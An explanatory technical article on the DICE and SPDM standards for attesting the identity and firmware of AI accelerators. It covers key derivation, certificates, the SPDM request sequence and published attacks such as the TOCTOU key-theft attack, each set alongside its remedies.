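# DICE and SPDM: standards for identifying AI accelerators and measuring their firmware

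## Why does an accelerator need to prove its identity and its firmware?

DICE and SPDM are open standards for finding out, from outside a chip, what the chip is and what code it has started. DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) comes from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body for hardware security standards, and specifies how a chip derives secret keys and certificates from its own secret and the code it boots. SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) comes from the DMTF, an industry association for server management standards, and defines the messages a server uses to query a chip and get signed answers. Both standards apply to many kinds of component, including storage drives. They matter for AI accelerators, the GPUs and similar processors that train and run AI models, because the people who depend on these chips often don't own or handle them.

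A company that rents a virtual machine with a GPU may want to check the GPU's model and firmware before loading a confidential AI model onto it. The operating system lists both, but it gets this information from the board through software that the cloud provider controls. Anyone who can replace the board's firmware or alter that software can falsify the information. A data-centre operator who receives boards from a reseller has much the same problem, as does an inspector checking whether the accelerators in a hall match a declaration.

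The remedy is to check a device before giving it anything valuable. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), from the internet standards body IETF, describes a manufacturer's server that releases a machine-learning model, or the key to decrypt it, only after the receiving device has passed a remote check. Similarly, the IETF's *EAT DA* (2026), a draft format for cloud machines, requires a third-party verifier to authenticate any device joining a protected virtual machine before the virtual machine trusts it.

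### Firmware, hashes and signatures

Firmware is the software a device needs to start and run its hardware. It is usually stored in rewritable memory, so the maker can repair it after sale, but an intruder may also be able to replace it. When the device powers on, it first runs the boot ROM, a small program that the maker permanently built into the silicon. The boot ROM loads the first piece of firmware and passes control to it. That piece loads the next, and so on until the device is ready. Each stage depends on the ones before it, because a corrupt early stage can load any code and skip the checks that should follow.

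A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. With SHA-384, one of the functions that SPDM supports, the string is 48 bytes long whether the input is one line of text or a whole firmware image. Changing a single bit of the input makes the output look entirely different, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A hash therefore identifies a piece of code without anyone having to send the code. In this field, such a hash is called a measurement. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Architecture* (2019) also uses the word for raw values, such as a version number, which a device reports without hashing them.

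A hash alone doesn't show where it came from, so malicious firmware can send the hash of the genuine release instead of its own. Digital signatures solve part of this problem. The signer keeps a private key secret and shares a matching public key. It signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. Whoever is checking the device first sends it a random number, called a nonce, which the device must include in what it signs. Otherwise an attacker could record a valid answer and replay it later.

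A certificate is a signed statement that links a public key to a name, which shows whose key it is. The organisation that signs it is called a certificate authority. Authorities can certify other authorities, forming a chain. The DMTF's 2019 overview shows a chain that runs from a root certificate through vendor and model certificates to the individual device's certificate. Someone who already trusts the root can check each signature in turn to confirm the device's own key.

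Certificates are public, so anyone can copy them onto a fake board. The chain therefore identifies a board only when the board also signs the nonce with the private key that matches the last certificate. Even then, the signature proves possession of the key, which identifies the board only if no other device has a copy. *RIoT* (England, Marochko and colleagues, 2016), the Microsoft paper that set out the idea behind DICE, warns that an attacker who extracts and clones the key can impersonate the device.

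### Secure boot and attestation

Chip makers also use signatures inside the device. In secure boot, each stage checks the maker's signature on the next piece of code and runs that code only if the signature is valid. The Open Compute Project, through which companies share data-centre hardware designs, bases its security model on this. The project's *OCP Security Announces version 1.0 specs for Root of Trust* requires every device to first have a root of trust, which is the hardware and fixed code that users must trust because no lower layer can check it. The root of trust verifies the device's firmware at boot and keeps it authentic during updates.

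Secure boot falls short for the company renting the GPU. The result of the check stays inside the chip, where the company cannot see it, and a firmware signature remains valid even after someone finds a flaw in the code.

Suppose a vendor releases firmware 1.0, researchers find a flaw that exposes the GPU's memory, and the vendor fixes it in 1.1. The vendor's signature on 1.0 stays valid, so a board whose owner never installed the update will still pass secure boot. A board on which an intruder has reinstalled 1.0 may pass too. Vendors can block such downgrades, but England and colleagues note that some let a device return to an earlier, possibly vulnerable version.

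Attestation handles the case by reporting which code the device loaded and letting someone else judge it. Versions 1.0 and 1.1 both have valid signatures, but their hashes differ, so a customer who insists on 1.1 can reject a board that reports the hash of 1.0. According to England and colleagues, people most often use attestation to prove that a device runs "up-to-date and patched code".

Attestation alone, however, does not stop a board from running hostile firmware until somebody reads the report and acts on it. Secure boot keeps unsigned code from starting. England and colleagues therefore treat the two as complements, which can share code for reading certificates.

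A measurement taken at boot identifies the code the device loaded, but it does not show that the code is free of flaws or that nobody has exploited one since. A device's signed report about itself is also unreliable if its firmware can read the signing key. An attacker who breaks into firmware 1.0 could steal the key and sign a report that lists the hash of 1.1, and both the signature and the hash would pass verification. DICE addresses this by making the keys depend on the firmware, so the flawed version never holds the repaired version's key. In the scheme that England and colleagues describe, installing a patch automatically gives the device new keys.

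### Who checks whom

Birkholz and colleagues name the parties in such a check, and the Trusted Computing Group has adopted these names for DICE. The *attester* is the device that produces the evidence, here the GPU with its signed measurements. The *endorser*, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the attester can produce evidence securely, for example by certifying its key. The *verifier* appraises the evidence, and the *relying party* acts on the result. In the rental case, the relying party is the company, or the program that holds the key to its model and must decide whether to release the key. The verifier might be software the company runs, or a service from the cloud provider or chip maker.

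The verifier also needs reference values, the measurements that a given firmware release should produce. Birkholz and colleagues assign these to a separate role, the reference value provider. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), a draft now out for public comment, classifies reference values as a kind of endorsement. The difference is mostly in terminology, since the manufacturer typically supplies both the reference values and the other endorsements.

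The verifier and the relying party make different decisions under different rules. A verifier may conclude that a GPU is genuine and runs firmware one release behind the latest. A hospital might then refuse to send it patient records, while an animation studio might still use it to render cartoons.

Evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the device sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a result and presents that result to the relying party. In the background-check model, the device gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier and receives the result. A check that needs a remote verifier fails when that verifier is unreachable. The relying party can avoid this by running the verifier on its own machine, provided it can obtain the certificates and reference values.

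One organisation may fill several roles. If a chip maker certifies the device, publishes the reference values and runs the verifier, the customer relies on the maker at every step. The customer can take over the verifier's role or give it to a third party. The endorser's role is much harder to move, because the lowest layer of a chip has nothing beneath it to measure it, so somebody has to vouch for it. For example, the Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) allows a manufacturer to update the DICE engine itself through a secure process. These updates do not appear in the measurements, so customers have to take them on trust.

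### Where the two standards came from

Many PCs and servers already have an attestation chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which protects keys and lets the machine report what software it runs. In 2016 England and colleagues described two situations in which a TPM is impractical. The first is securing a tiny connected device, where the extra chip would add too much cost and use too much power. The second is protecting the TPM itself, which is complex software that needs updates in the field and has no second TPM to help it recover from a break-in.

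The alternative, RIoT (for "Robust Internet-of-Things"), requires very little hardware support. The chip needs its own secret, at least 256 bits long, and a small piece of unchangeable code that reads the secret at the start of boot. It also needs a mechanism, such as a latch, that blocks access to the secret before any other code runs. In the simplest case, the unchangeable code does little more than compute a single keyed hash, so keeping it free of exploitable bugs is realistic.

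The Trusted Computing Group released the DICE architecture in September 2017, and Microsoft, Micron and STMicroelectronics offered material on how to use it. By January 2018 Dennis Mattoon, who co-wrote the RIoT paper, was chairing the group's DICE committee (Trusted Computing Group, *DICE Provides Trust Foundation and Security to IOT and Embedded Devices*, 2018). The hardware specification still names its audience as designers of programmable components who have no access to a TPM.

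A data-centre accelerator is a large device, and the price of a security chip would hardly matter. But the TPM on the server's motherboard cannot directly inspect what happens inside the accelerator. A TPM relies on other components to send it measurements, and the accelerator starts its own firmware on its own processors. The Open Compute Project therefore leaves attestation of the whole platform to the motherboard's TPM and has a separate specification for peripherals, which calls for a unique identity in every device.

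SPDM came out of a DMTF working group that was already writing the protocols server components use to exchange management data, such as sensor readings and firmware updates. In September 2018 the DMTF (2018) announced a security task force within that group. The task force's plan, DMTF's *Security Requirements for PMCI Standards and Protocols* (2018), called for a specification that would work on existing hardware designs without changing the silicon, and that other standards bodies could cite. The task force also preferred to build on existing protocols, and some of SPDM's first version derives from the USB authentication standard. The DMTF published version 1.0.0 of its *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2019) in December 2019.

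*Looking Forward*, from the open-source firmware project TianoCore, likens SPDM to a version of TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, adapted for two devices on one platform. The first version of SPDM covered authentication and measurements, and version 1.1 added encrypted sessions. In March 2026 the DMTF announced that the international standards organisations ISO and IEC had adopted the SPDM specifications, including version 1.3.1 of the core protocol.

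### What each standard leaves to the other

SPDM carries the questions put to a device and the device's answers. The DMTF's 2018 requirements excluded how a device first gets its identity and keys, how it measures its firmware, and what security policy the questioner applies. The specification would allow for a root of trust but would not define or require one.

DICE works on the chip's side of that boundary, where it makes the keys and ties them to measured code. A verifier also needs reference values, because it can't interpret a 48-byte hash without a list of known hashes to compare it with. The two standards have also become more closely aligned. According to SNIA's *SPDM* (2025), a working-group presentation, SPDM has since version 1.2 allowed certificates that a device derives from its own device certificate, which suits DICE. The Trusted Computing Group publishes a specification for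 joining DICE evidence to SPDM, and in September 2026 it announced joint development work with the DMTF on how devices recognise each other.

A maker can adopt either standard without the other. A chip with one fixed key from the factory can answer SPDM requests, and a chip with DICE can send its certificates over a private protocol. "Supports SPDM" on a data sheet therefore doesn't establish how the chip guards its keys or which code took the measurements. A buyer has to ask about both separately, because a signed answer can't be trusted if the signing key isn't secure.

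## How does DICE derive an identity from firmware?

DICE derives a chip's signing keys from a secret called the Compound Device Identifier (CDI). The DICE engine computes the CDI from the Unique Device Secret (UDS), a random value that differs from chip to chip, and a measurement of the first measured code (FMC), the first code to run after the engine finishes. The CDI stays the same from boot to boot unless the FMC changes, in which case every key the chip derives from the CDI also changes.

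### One boot, from reset to hand-over

The Trusted Computing Group's hardware specification fixes the order of events:

1. The chip resets, which starts the DICE engine and gives it access to the UDS.
2. The engine hashes the first measured code. It may also include hardware state and configuration settings that could affect how that code runs.
3. The engine combines the UDS and the measurement in a one-way function. The result is the CDI.
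4. The engine blocks access to the UDS until the next reset and erases any copies from memory.
5. The engine puts the CDI where only the first measured code can reach it, and starts that code.

Chip designers can block access to the UDS in several ways. The specification's examples include memory that can be read only once per boot and hardware that checks whether the processor is executing the engine's own instructions.

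Step 5 is open to attack if the engine reloads the code from storage after checking it, because an attacker could swap the code between the check and the start. *DICE* (Tao, Rastogi and colleagues, 2021) describes an engine that copies the first code into working memory, checks the maker's signature on it and hashes it. The engine must then start exactly that copy.

How the UDS gets into the chip affects how much a buyer must take on trust. Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, a public set of implementation choices that does not claim to be a formal standard, allows three methods. In the first, the maker generates the UDS on its own systems, programs it into the chip and destroys the original. The maker's systems hold the complete UDS for a while, so the buyer has to trust that the maker deleted it. In the second, the chip combines its own randomness with randomness injected in the factory,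 and the factory certifies the resulting public key. The third works like the second, except that an online authority issues the certificate later, on request. In both of these methods, the complete UDS never exists outside the chip.

### Two formulas for the CDI

The hardware specification gives two ways to compute the CDI:

```
CDI = H( UDS || H(FMC) )
CDI = HMAC( UDS, H(FMC) )
```

In the first formula, the double bar joins the UDS and the measurement end to end, and the hash function H hashes the result. The second uses HMAC, a standard method for hashing a message with a secret key, with the UDS as the key and the measurement as the message. Both formulas are one-way, so someone who knows the CDI and the measurement can't work out the UDS. The maker may choose either because no outside party has to repeat the calculation.

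The specification nevertheless rates HMAC as the better protection for the UDS. A strength of *n* bits means that the best attack takes about 2ⁿ steps. HMAC provides as many bits of strength as the hash has in its output (256 for SHA-256), while the same hash function used alone provides about half as many.

The halving comes from collisions, pairs of different inputs with the same output. Each new output can match any earlier one, so a search for any matching pair succeeds after about 2¹²⁸ attempts. The lower rating is cautious, since a collision would not by itself reveal the UDS, but HMAC takes little more computation and avoids the question of whether collisions matter here.

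With either formula, the length of the UDS limits the strength of every key the chip derives from it. A key derived from a 128-bit UDS has at most 128 bits of strength, whatever algorithm uses it.

### From one layer to the next

DICE calls the successive stages of firmware layers, and the first measured code is layer 0. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Certificate Profiles* (2026), a draft, each layer repeats the engine's calculation with its own CDI in place of the UDS:

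```
CDI(n+1) = KDF( CDI(n), H(layer n+1) )
```

A key derivation function (KDF) is a one-way function that turns one secret into another. HMAC can serve as a KDF. Layer 0 measures layer 1, computes a CDI for it and passes the CDI to layer 1. Layer 1 does the same for layer 2, so the last CDI depends on the UDS and on every layer that ran before.

This works only if a layer can't access the CDI of the layer below. If hostile code in layer 1 could use layer 0's CDI, it could combine it with the published hash of the genuine layer 1 and derive the genuine layer's keys. For this reason, Google's profile also forbids a lower layer from offering a service that uses its CDI on behalf of the layer above.

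A CDI must stay secret, so a chip can't show it to a verifier. Instead, each layer uses its CDI to generate a key pair and publishes only the public half. In the arrangement Tao and colleagues describe, layer 0 derives a device identity key from its CDI. The maker collects the public half in the factory and issues a certificate for it, which gives the chip its long-lived identity, or IDevID. At every boot, layer 0 also derives an alias key from its CDI and the measurement of layer 1. It signs a certificate for the alias key with the identity key, then passes the alias key up to layer 1. *The Lazarus Effect* (Huber, Hristozov and colleagues, 2020) explains that layer 0 also wipes its CDI and the private identity key before less trusted software runs.

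If there are more layers, layer 1 certifies a key for layer 2 in the same way. The chain of signatures runs from the maker's root through the identity key to the last alias key, which signs the verifier's nonce.

The Trusted Computing Group's draft attestation architecture lets a chip generate a key pair once and store it, instead of regenerating it at every boot. Regeneration may be impractical under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. The standard requires keys to come from an approved random bit generator, which the chip would have to restart from the same seed each time. The chip can encrypt the stored pair with a second key that depends on the CDI. If the firmware changes, the CDI changes too, so the chip computes the wrong key and can't decrypt the pair.

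Keys derived from firmware work well for attestation but not for encrypting stored data. If a chip encrypted a disk with a key from its CDI, the next firmware update would change the key and make the disk unreadable. Google's profile therefore allows a second, "sealing" CDI. It leaves out the code hash and uses only stable inputs, such as the identity of the authority whose signatures the chip accepts, so it stays the same after an update.

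### What the certificates contain

DICE adds an extension called DiceTcbInfo, or TcbInfo for short, to the ordinary certificate. TCB stands for "trusted computing base", the parts of a system on which its security depends. The layer that issues the certificate uses TcbInfo to describe the code it has measured and is about to start. Because the code doesn't describe itself, a malicious layer 1 can't insert a false description of itself. But the description is only as reliable as the layers beneath that code, so a verifier has to check those first.

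The fields identify the vendor, model, version and layer number, and list one or more hashes with the algorithms that produced them. Another field gives a security version number. Vendors conventionally raise it when they fix a vulnerability, so a verifier can require a value of at least 7, for example, without knowing every acceptable hash.

A set of flags reports conditions that a hash may not reveal. One flag means that the code can be debugged, another that it is recovering from a failure, and a third that it is not measured again after being loaded into memory. A separate mask shows which flags are meaningful. If the mask covers the debug flag and the flag is off, debugging is inactive, but if the mask omits the flag, the verifier cannot tell whether debugging is active.

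The Trusted Computing Group also links this description to the keys by requiring the evidence to include everything that goes into a CDI, except values that physically can't change. Any change in the CDI therefore comes with a visible change in the evidence.

Many devices have no trustworthy clock, so the Trusted Computing Group lets them issue certificates with an expiry date of the last second of the year 9999, which by convention means they never expire. A certificate for firmware with a known flaw therefore remains valid until somebody revokes it. A revocation list can list TcbInfo values instead of a certificate's serial number. Verifiers then reject every certificate that matches those values, so a single entry can revoke the certificates for a flawed release on every chip.

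In the July 2026 draft of version 1.3 of the attestation architecture, TcbInfo has a field called `integrityRegisters` that was not in the Trusted Computing Group's version 1.1 of January 2024. It lists named or numbered registers, each holding hashes in one or more algorithms. The field suits things that a single hash of one image describes poorly, such as a sequence of boot events, an accumulation of updates made while the device runs, or a bundle of related files. The names let a verifier match the entries to reference values even when the two lists are in a different order. The draft may still change, and it carries a warning not to design products from it.

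### A worked example

This example uses a chip with three layers: a small boot loader (layer 0), security firmware (layer 1) and the main firmware (layer 2). Layers 1 and 2 each get an alias key from their own CDI. Each hash is shown as four invented characters, though real hashes are at least 32 bytes long. The last column shows the same chip after a one-byte change to layer 1.

| Item | Where it comes from | Original | After the change |
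|---|---|---|---|
| UDS | Factory | 7c21 | 7c21 |
| Layer 0 hash | Boot loader | a41f | a41f |
| CDI 0 | HMAC(7c21, a41f) | 39b6 | 39b6 |
| Identity key | CDI 0 | Key A | Key A |
| Identity certificate | Signed by the maker | Valid for key A | Same certificate |
| Layer 1 hash | Security firmware | 5d02 | **90fa** |
| CDI 1 | HMAC(CDI 0, layer 1 hash) | c70e | **62c3** |
| Alias key 1 | CDI 1 | Key B | **Key D** |
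| Certificate for alias key 1 | Signed with key A | Lists 5d02 | **New, lists 90fa** |
| Layer 2 hash | Main firmware | e88b | e88b |
| CDI 2 | HMAC(CDI 1, layer 2 hash) | 14d9 | **f015** |
| Alias key 2 | CDI 2 | Key C | **Key E** |
| Certificate for alias key 2 | Signed with alias key 1 | Lists e88b | **New, still lists e88b** |

The identity key and the maker's certificate stay the same, so a verifier can still identify the chip. Every key from layer 1 upwards is new, including the key for the main firmware, even though the main firmware itself has not changed.

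The modified chip still produces a valid certificate chain. Key A signs a certificate for key D, as it did for key B, because layer 0 certifies whatever it measures. A verifier who checks only the signatures will accept the altered firmware. To detect the change, the verifier has to compare 90fa with the reference value 5d02.

The altered firmware can't report 5d02 with a signature from key B or C. Signing would require the secret c70e, which comes only from combining 39b6 with 5d02, and layer 0 has already wiped 39b6.

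Restoring the original byte brings back the values 5d02, c70e and 14d9, along with the old keys. Similarly, if an intruder reinstalls an old release with a known flaw, the chip recreates that release's keys, and their certificates are valid unless someone has revoked them.

A change to layer 2 alone would replace only the last CDI, its key and its certificate. A change to layer 0 would replace every CDI and key, so the maker's certificate would no longer match any key on the chip.

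### Updating the earliest code

Tao and colleagues note that fixing a flaw in layer 0 invalidates the maker's certificate, and that issuing new certificates for devices in the field may mean recalling them. Because this is expensive, makers have a reason to keep layer 0 small and change it rarely, or to build it permanently into the chip. The Trusted Computing Group changed the term "first mutable code" to "first measured code" because layer 0 isn't always changeable.

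An update also prevents an operator's server from distinguishing a known device running new firmware from an unknown one. Huber and colleagues point out that nobody can predict the device's new CDI, because it depends on a UDS that only the engine can read. Their extension, DICE++, adds a small piece of code that never changes. On first boot, this code creates an identifier and a secret and shares both with the server. After an update, it derives a key from the secret and the hash of the new code, and the new code uses that key to compute a token. The server can compute the same token, so a match confirms the device's identity and that the update was installed. The drawback is that the server must store a secret for every device.

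Google's profile instead avoids the problem by having the engine derive one key pair directly from the UDS, without any firmware measurement. The maker certifies the public key. At each boot, the engine uses this key pair to certify layer 0's key, then destroys the private half before handing over control. The chip therefore keeps its certified identity when layer 0 changes. But the engine needs extra code to generate key pairs and write certificates, and the maker may be unable to repair that code. The profile suggests reserving about 8 kilobytes of ROM for it, in addition to the space for the cryptographic routines.

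### Debug ports and changes to the engine

A debug port lets engineers, or an attacker, inspect and control a running chip. The Trusted Computing Group's hardware specification allows the port to open only at reset, or when software that runs after DICE explicitly enables it. While the port is open, any read of the UDS, even by the DICE engine itself, must fail or return an unrelated value such as all zeros. A chip that starts in debug mode therefore can't compute its usual CDI or derive its usual keys. If software opens the port later in the boot, the UDS is still safe, but the CDI and keys for that session already exist. The verifier gets some warning of this from the debug flag in TcbInfo.

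The specification permits both immutable and updatable engines. An immutable engine must be fixed by the time the device leaves manufacturing. An updatable engine may be changed only by its manufacturer and must still meet the specification after every update. These updates are not measured and should not change the CDI, so two chips can return identical evidence while running different engine code. If an update does change the CDI, the specification strongly recommends certifying the new identity.

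This makes the update process as important to a buyer as the engine itself. Anyone who can sign an engine update could in principle install an engine that leaks the UDS, and the chip's measurements would look the same as before. An immutable engine removes that risk, but bugs in it can't be fixed.

### When the running code changes after boot

DICE measures code before it starts. *A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation* (Hristozov, Wettermann and Huber, 2022) shows how an attack can exploit the gap between taking that measurement and relying on it. TOCTOU is short for "time of check to time of use".

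In one demonstration, genuine firmware boots and receives its alias key. An attacker then exploits a bug in the running top layer, copies the key and its certificate into permanent storage, and alters the firmware. At the next boot, DICE correctly measures the altered code and gives it a new key. The malware instead signs with the stolen key, whose certificate still lists the hash of the genuine release. The verifier sends a nonce, receives a valid signature and accepts the device. The nonce proves that the signature is new, but the malware can sign any nonce because it holds the key.

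The researchers used a Bluetooth microcontroller, a small low-cost chip, and put the bug into its firmware themselves. They limited their claims to devices of this class, which often lack the memory protections common on larger computers. The attack requires an exploitable bug in the top layer and direct access from that layer to the private key. Accelerators may differ on both points. A design that keeps keys in a separate component, such as the DICE Protection Environment that the Trusted Computing Group recommends as a protection against leaks, would prevent the attacker from copying the key.

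Hristozov and colleagues compare five remedies:

- **Updating the firmware** gives the device a new key, and a device that can't attest with it is exposed. The update must fix the bug, though, or the attacker simply steals the new key as well. The bug may also go unnoticed for years.
- **Secure boot** refuses to start the altered firmware, but the malware can avoid restarting. The paper therefore pairs secure boot with a timer that resets the device unless a remote server keeps sending signed permission to continue. This needs extra hardware or a protected area on the processor, and a forced reset could be dangerous in a car.
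- **Adding a fresh input to the key derivation**, such as a counter or a number from the verifier, gives the device a new key at every boot. A key stolen earlier is then worthless. The device has to store the input and must restart for each new attestation.
- **Attesting first and then deleting the key** leaves nothing to steal by the time the device opens its network connections. This too requires a restart for every attestation.
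- **Writing firmware in a memory-safe language** such as Rust prevents many of the bugs that such attacks rely on, at the cost of rewriting existing code.

The researchers favour the fresh input or early deletion for most uses. Both would be awkward during a training run, because each new check would interrupt the accelerator's work. Secure boot stops altered firmware from starting on the chip, but if the attacker has already sent the key elsewhere, that copy keeps working until verifiers stop accepting its certificate.

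### A formally verified implementation

Bugs in the lowest layers would do more damage than bugs at the top, because the lowest layers handle the UDS and the identity key. Tao and colleagues therefore wrote an implementation, DICE*, and mathematically proved properties of it using F*, a programming language in which the programmer states what the code must do and a computer checks the proof that it does. A tool then translates the checked program into ordinary C. The engine is 205 lines of C and layer 0 is 5,051. Checking all the proofs takes about 12 minutes on a workstation.

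The proofs cover the DICE engine and layer 0. They show that both compute the correct CDI, keys and certificates, contain no memory errors such as buffer overflows, and never put a secret in an output. They also show that the code's branches and memory accesses don't depend on secret values, which rules out attacks that infer a key from timing or cache behaviour.

The library that writes certificates accounts for 16,564 of the 24,241 lines of F* for layer 0. Certificate formats are intricate, and a faulty encoder might write the same certificate for two different measurements. An attacker could then load hostile firmware and receive a certificate that lists the genuine firmware's hash.

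On a microcontroller from STMicroelectronics, the verified engine took 689 milliseconds and a handwritten version took 786. Layer 0 took 208 milliseconds in the verified version and 313 in the handwritten one. The two versions used different signature algorithms, which explains why the verified engine was faster. The result shows that verification doesn't have to slow a device down.

The guarantees depend on unverified parts, including the proof tools, the C compiler and all chip-specific code, which on the test device came to 38 lines of assembly and 815 lines of C. That code includes the step that locks the UDS. The verified engine calls a function to do this, but on this chip the function is empty, and the unverified boot loader does the locking. The guarantees also don't cover attacks on the factory and supply chain, or physical attacks such as disturbing the chip to make it miscalculate.

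The proofs stop at layer 0, below the code that Hristozov and colleagues attacked. Even if a chip runs DICE* correctly and issues a correct certificate for its main firmware, a bug in that firmware could later expose the alias key.

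## How does SPDM question a device?

In SPDM, one party sends requests and a device answers them. The DMTF calls the first the requester and the second the responder. When a driver on a server checks an accelerator before using it, the driver is the requester throughout the connection. It sends seven requests, waiting for each reply before sending the next. The first three settle how the two sides will communicate, the next two fetch certificates, and the last two require the accelerator to sign data.

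Version 1.4 of the DMTF's specification makes only the first three of these requests mandatory. A device can therefore conform to SPDM even if it can't prove its identity or report its firmware, so a buyer has to ask which optional messages it supports.

### Agreeing on a version and algorithms

`GET_VERSION` consists of only a four-byte header, which always gives the version as 1.0 so that every device can read it. The accelerator replies with the versions it supports, and the driver should pick the latest one that both support. The request also makes the accelerator discard everything it had agreed with that requester, including any open sessions.

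The driver sends `GET_CAPABILITIES` to list the features it supports, and the accelerator replies with its own. The reply is mostly flags, which show, for example, whether the device holds certificates and whether it answers challenges. A two-bit field shows whether it offers signed measurements, only unsigned ones, or none. The two sides also exchange their message buffer sizes, which may be as small as 42 bytes, and the time they need for cryptographic work. Simple replies are normally due within 100 milliseconds, but each device sets its own time limit for signing.

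In `NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS`, the driver lists the algorithms it supports for hashing, signing and other tasks, and the accelerator chooses one for each task. If the driver offers SHA-384 and SHA3-384 to a device that supports SHA-256 and SHA-384, they use SHA-384.

These replies don't prove anything yet, because they are unsigned. Someone who controls the connection could delete the stronger algorithms from the driver's list or the newer versions from the accelerator's list. The driver will detect the change later, when it checks the accelerator's signature, which also covers these early messages.

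### Fetching the certificates

A certificate chain can be thousands of bytes long, and management connections are often slow. The driver therefore begins with `GET_DIGESTS`, which returns a hash of each certificate chain on the device. If the driver has already checked a chain with the same hash, it can use its stored copy.

Otherwise the driver sends `GET_CERTIFICATE` with the number of the chain it wants. The accelerator may return the chain in several parts. In one of the DMTF's examples, a device with a small buffer sends a 2,560-byte chain in parts of 2,048 and 512 bytes. The driver then checks the chain. A fake board could send a copy of a valid chain, so the driver still has to challenge the device.

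### The challenge

The driver sends a `CHALLENGE` request to check that the device holds the private key matching its certificate. The request contains a number identifying a certificate chain and a random 32-byte nonce. The device replies with `CHALLENGE_AUTH`, which contains a hash of the chain, a second nonce chosen by the device, and a signature.

The signature covers a transcript, which is a record of the messages in the order they were sent. The driver and the accelerator each keep their own. The transcript contains the three negotiation requests and their replies, then any certificate messages, then the challenge and the reply up to the signature. The accelerator hashes and signs its transcript, and the driver checks the signature against its own. If anyone changes even one bit of a message in transit, the two transcripts differ and the check fails.

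The driver's nonce prevents replays. The accelerator adds its own nonce to stop a hostile requester from dictating every byte that the device signs, which could yield a signature that is useful elsewhere. Each signature also includes a fixed phrase that names its purpose, "challenge_auth signing" or "measurements signing", so nobody can pass off one kind as the other.

A valid reply proves that something holding the private key answered this particular challenge, but not where that key is. A fake board could forward the challenge to a genuine accelerator in another machine and return the genuine reply.

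The driver can also ask for a summary of the measurements to be included in the same reply. To produce it, the accelerator joins its measurement blocks in order and hashes the result. A verifier that knows every expected block can calculate the expected hash and compare the two, but if they differ, it can't identify which block is responsible.

### Signed and unsigned measurements

`GET_MEASUREMENTS` returns the individual measurements. The driver can request the total count, a single measurement by number, or all of them at once. To get a signature, it sets a flag and includes a new nonce. The accelerator then signs a second transcript, which consists of the negotiation messages and the measurement requests and replies.

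This transcript leaves out the certificate messages, and sending `GET_MEASUREMENTS` clears the separate transcript that the accelerator was keeping for the challenge. If the driver asks for measurements before the challenge, no signature will cover the certificate messages it has just exchanged. The DMTF therefore recommends completing at least one challenge before requesting measurements.

Unsigned measurements prove little, because anyone can send the published hash of the genuine firmware. They can still help an administrator take inventory or find a board that missed an update, as long as nobody is faking the measurements. Measurements sent inside an encrypted session are better protected, because the session's keys authenticate them.

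The driver can request several measurements without signatures, then ask for one with the last reply. That signature covers the whole series. But if the driver sends any other kind of request in between, the accelerator starts a new transcript, and the signature won't cover the earlier replies. The DMTF therefore advises requesters not to use any measurement until they have verified the signature.

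A device can put a new signature on old measurements. The `MEAS_FRESH_CAP` capability flag shows whether the device recalculates its measurements for each request. If the flag is off, the device may return values from its last reset, which could be months ago on a busy server. A requester that needs current values then has to reset the device first.

Some devices can update their firmware without a reset. If an update changes the measurements during a connection, the accelerator must refuse or ignore further requests outside a session until the driver starts again with `GET_VERSION`. The driver can also request the measurements of a pending update to check it before it takes effect.

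### Inside a measurement block

Each measurement arrives in a block with a fixed layout. The table shows two invented blocks, one with a SHA-384 hash of the security firmware from the earlier DICE example and one with that firmware's security version number.

| Field | Length in bytes | Firmware hash | Security version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Format | 1 | DMTF | DMTF |
| Length of the remaining fields | 2 | 51 | 11 |
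| Type | 1 | Updatable firmware, hash | Security version number, raw value |
| Length of the value | 2 | 48 | 8 |
| Value | 48 or 8 | 5d02… | 7 |

One bit of the type field shows whether the value is a hash or raw, and the other seven identify what the device measured. The types include permanent boot code, updatable firmware and its version numbers, hardware configuration, and firmware configuration. A requester can ask for raw values, but the device may return a hash instead if the data is confidential.

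The DMTF lets each maker decide what block indices 1 to 239 mean, so index 1 might be the boot loader on one accelerator and a configuration table on another. To interpret the blocks, a verifier needs the maker's documentation or a manifest, which is a block that describes the others. The manifest has a reserved index, 253, but its contents often follow the maker's own format, so even a program that can read SPDM messages from every maker will need maker-specific information to interpret them.

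SPDM reserves index 254 for the device's mode. It can show whether the device is in normal operation, in recovery, or back with the manufacturer for repair. It can also show whether invasive debugging is active now, or has been active since the last reset or since the device left manufacturing. Invasive debugging gives access to keys or lets someone change the firmware, and the DMTF says nobody should trust a device while it is on. As with the flags in DICE certificates, a separate mask shows which of these conditions the device can report.

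Version 1.3 added a type for sequences of events, which uses the same method as a TPM:

```
new value = H( old value || new data )
```

The value starts as all zeros, and the device repeats the calculation for each event. The result depends on every event and their order. The device can also supply a log of the events, so a verifier can repeat the calculation and compare the results.

### Certificate slots

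An SPDM device keeps its certificate chains in up to eight slots, numbered 0 to 7. Slot 0 holds the default chain, which normally comes from the manufacturer. A server builder or the owner's IT department can fill the others if the device supports this.

To install a new certificate chain, the owner asks the device for a certificate signing request, a standard file that contains the device's public key. The owner's certificate authority issues a certificate for that key, and the owner writes the new chain to a slot with `SET_CERTIFICATE`. Outside a trusted environment such as a secure factory, the write must happen in an encrypted session. The DMTF recommends writing to slot 0 only in a trusted environment.

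Suppose a data centre puts its own certificate in slot 1 of every accelerator it installs. If a technician swaps one for another genuine board of the same model, the replacement will pass a check against the maker's chain in slot 0 but fail a check against slot 1, because the data centre never certified it. The data centre can also give its certificates an expiry date, whereas the DMTF recommends that the device's certificate in slot 0 never expire.

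By default, a device has one key pair for each signature algorithm, however many certificate slots it fills. The owner's certificate then covers the same key as the maker's, so the owner still has to trust the maker to protect that key. SPDM 1.3 allows several key pairs for one algorithm, and a device may let the requester ask for a new key pair.

The core specification doesn't specify who may change a slot. SNIA's *SPDM Post-Quantum, Authorization, and Storage* (2025), a conference presentation by the SPDM working group, describes a companion standard for this, which was then still being prepared. A device would store credentials for authorised users and link each credential to a policy, such as permission to update firmware. The working group asks other standards bodies and vendors to write most of the policies.

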